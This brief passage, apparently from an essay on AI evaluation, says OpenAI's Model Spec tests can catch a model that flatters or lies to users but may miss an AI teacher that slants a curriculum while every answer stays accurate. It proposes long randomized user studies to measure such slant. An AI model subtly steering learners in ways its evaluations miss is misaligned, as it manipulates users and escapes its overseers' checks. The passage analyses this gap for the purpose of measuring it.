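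OpenAI has released tests that compare its models' behaviour with the *Model Spec*, using a few example scenarios for each part. These tests can catch a model that flatters or lies to a user, but they are less suited to catching a slanted curriculum, because every answer in it might be accurate and helpful. To measure that slant, a company would have to give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of its teacher, let them learn for months, and compare their later choices.
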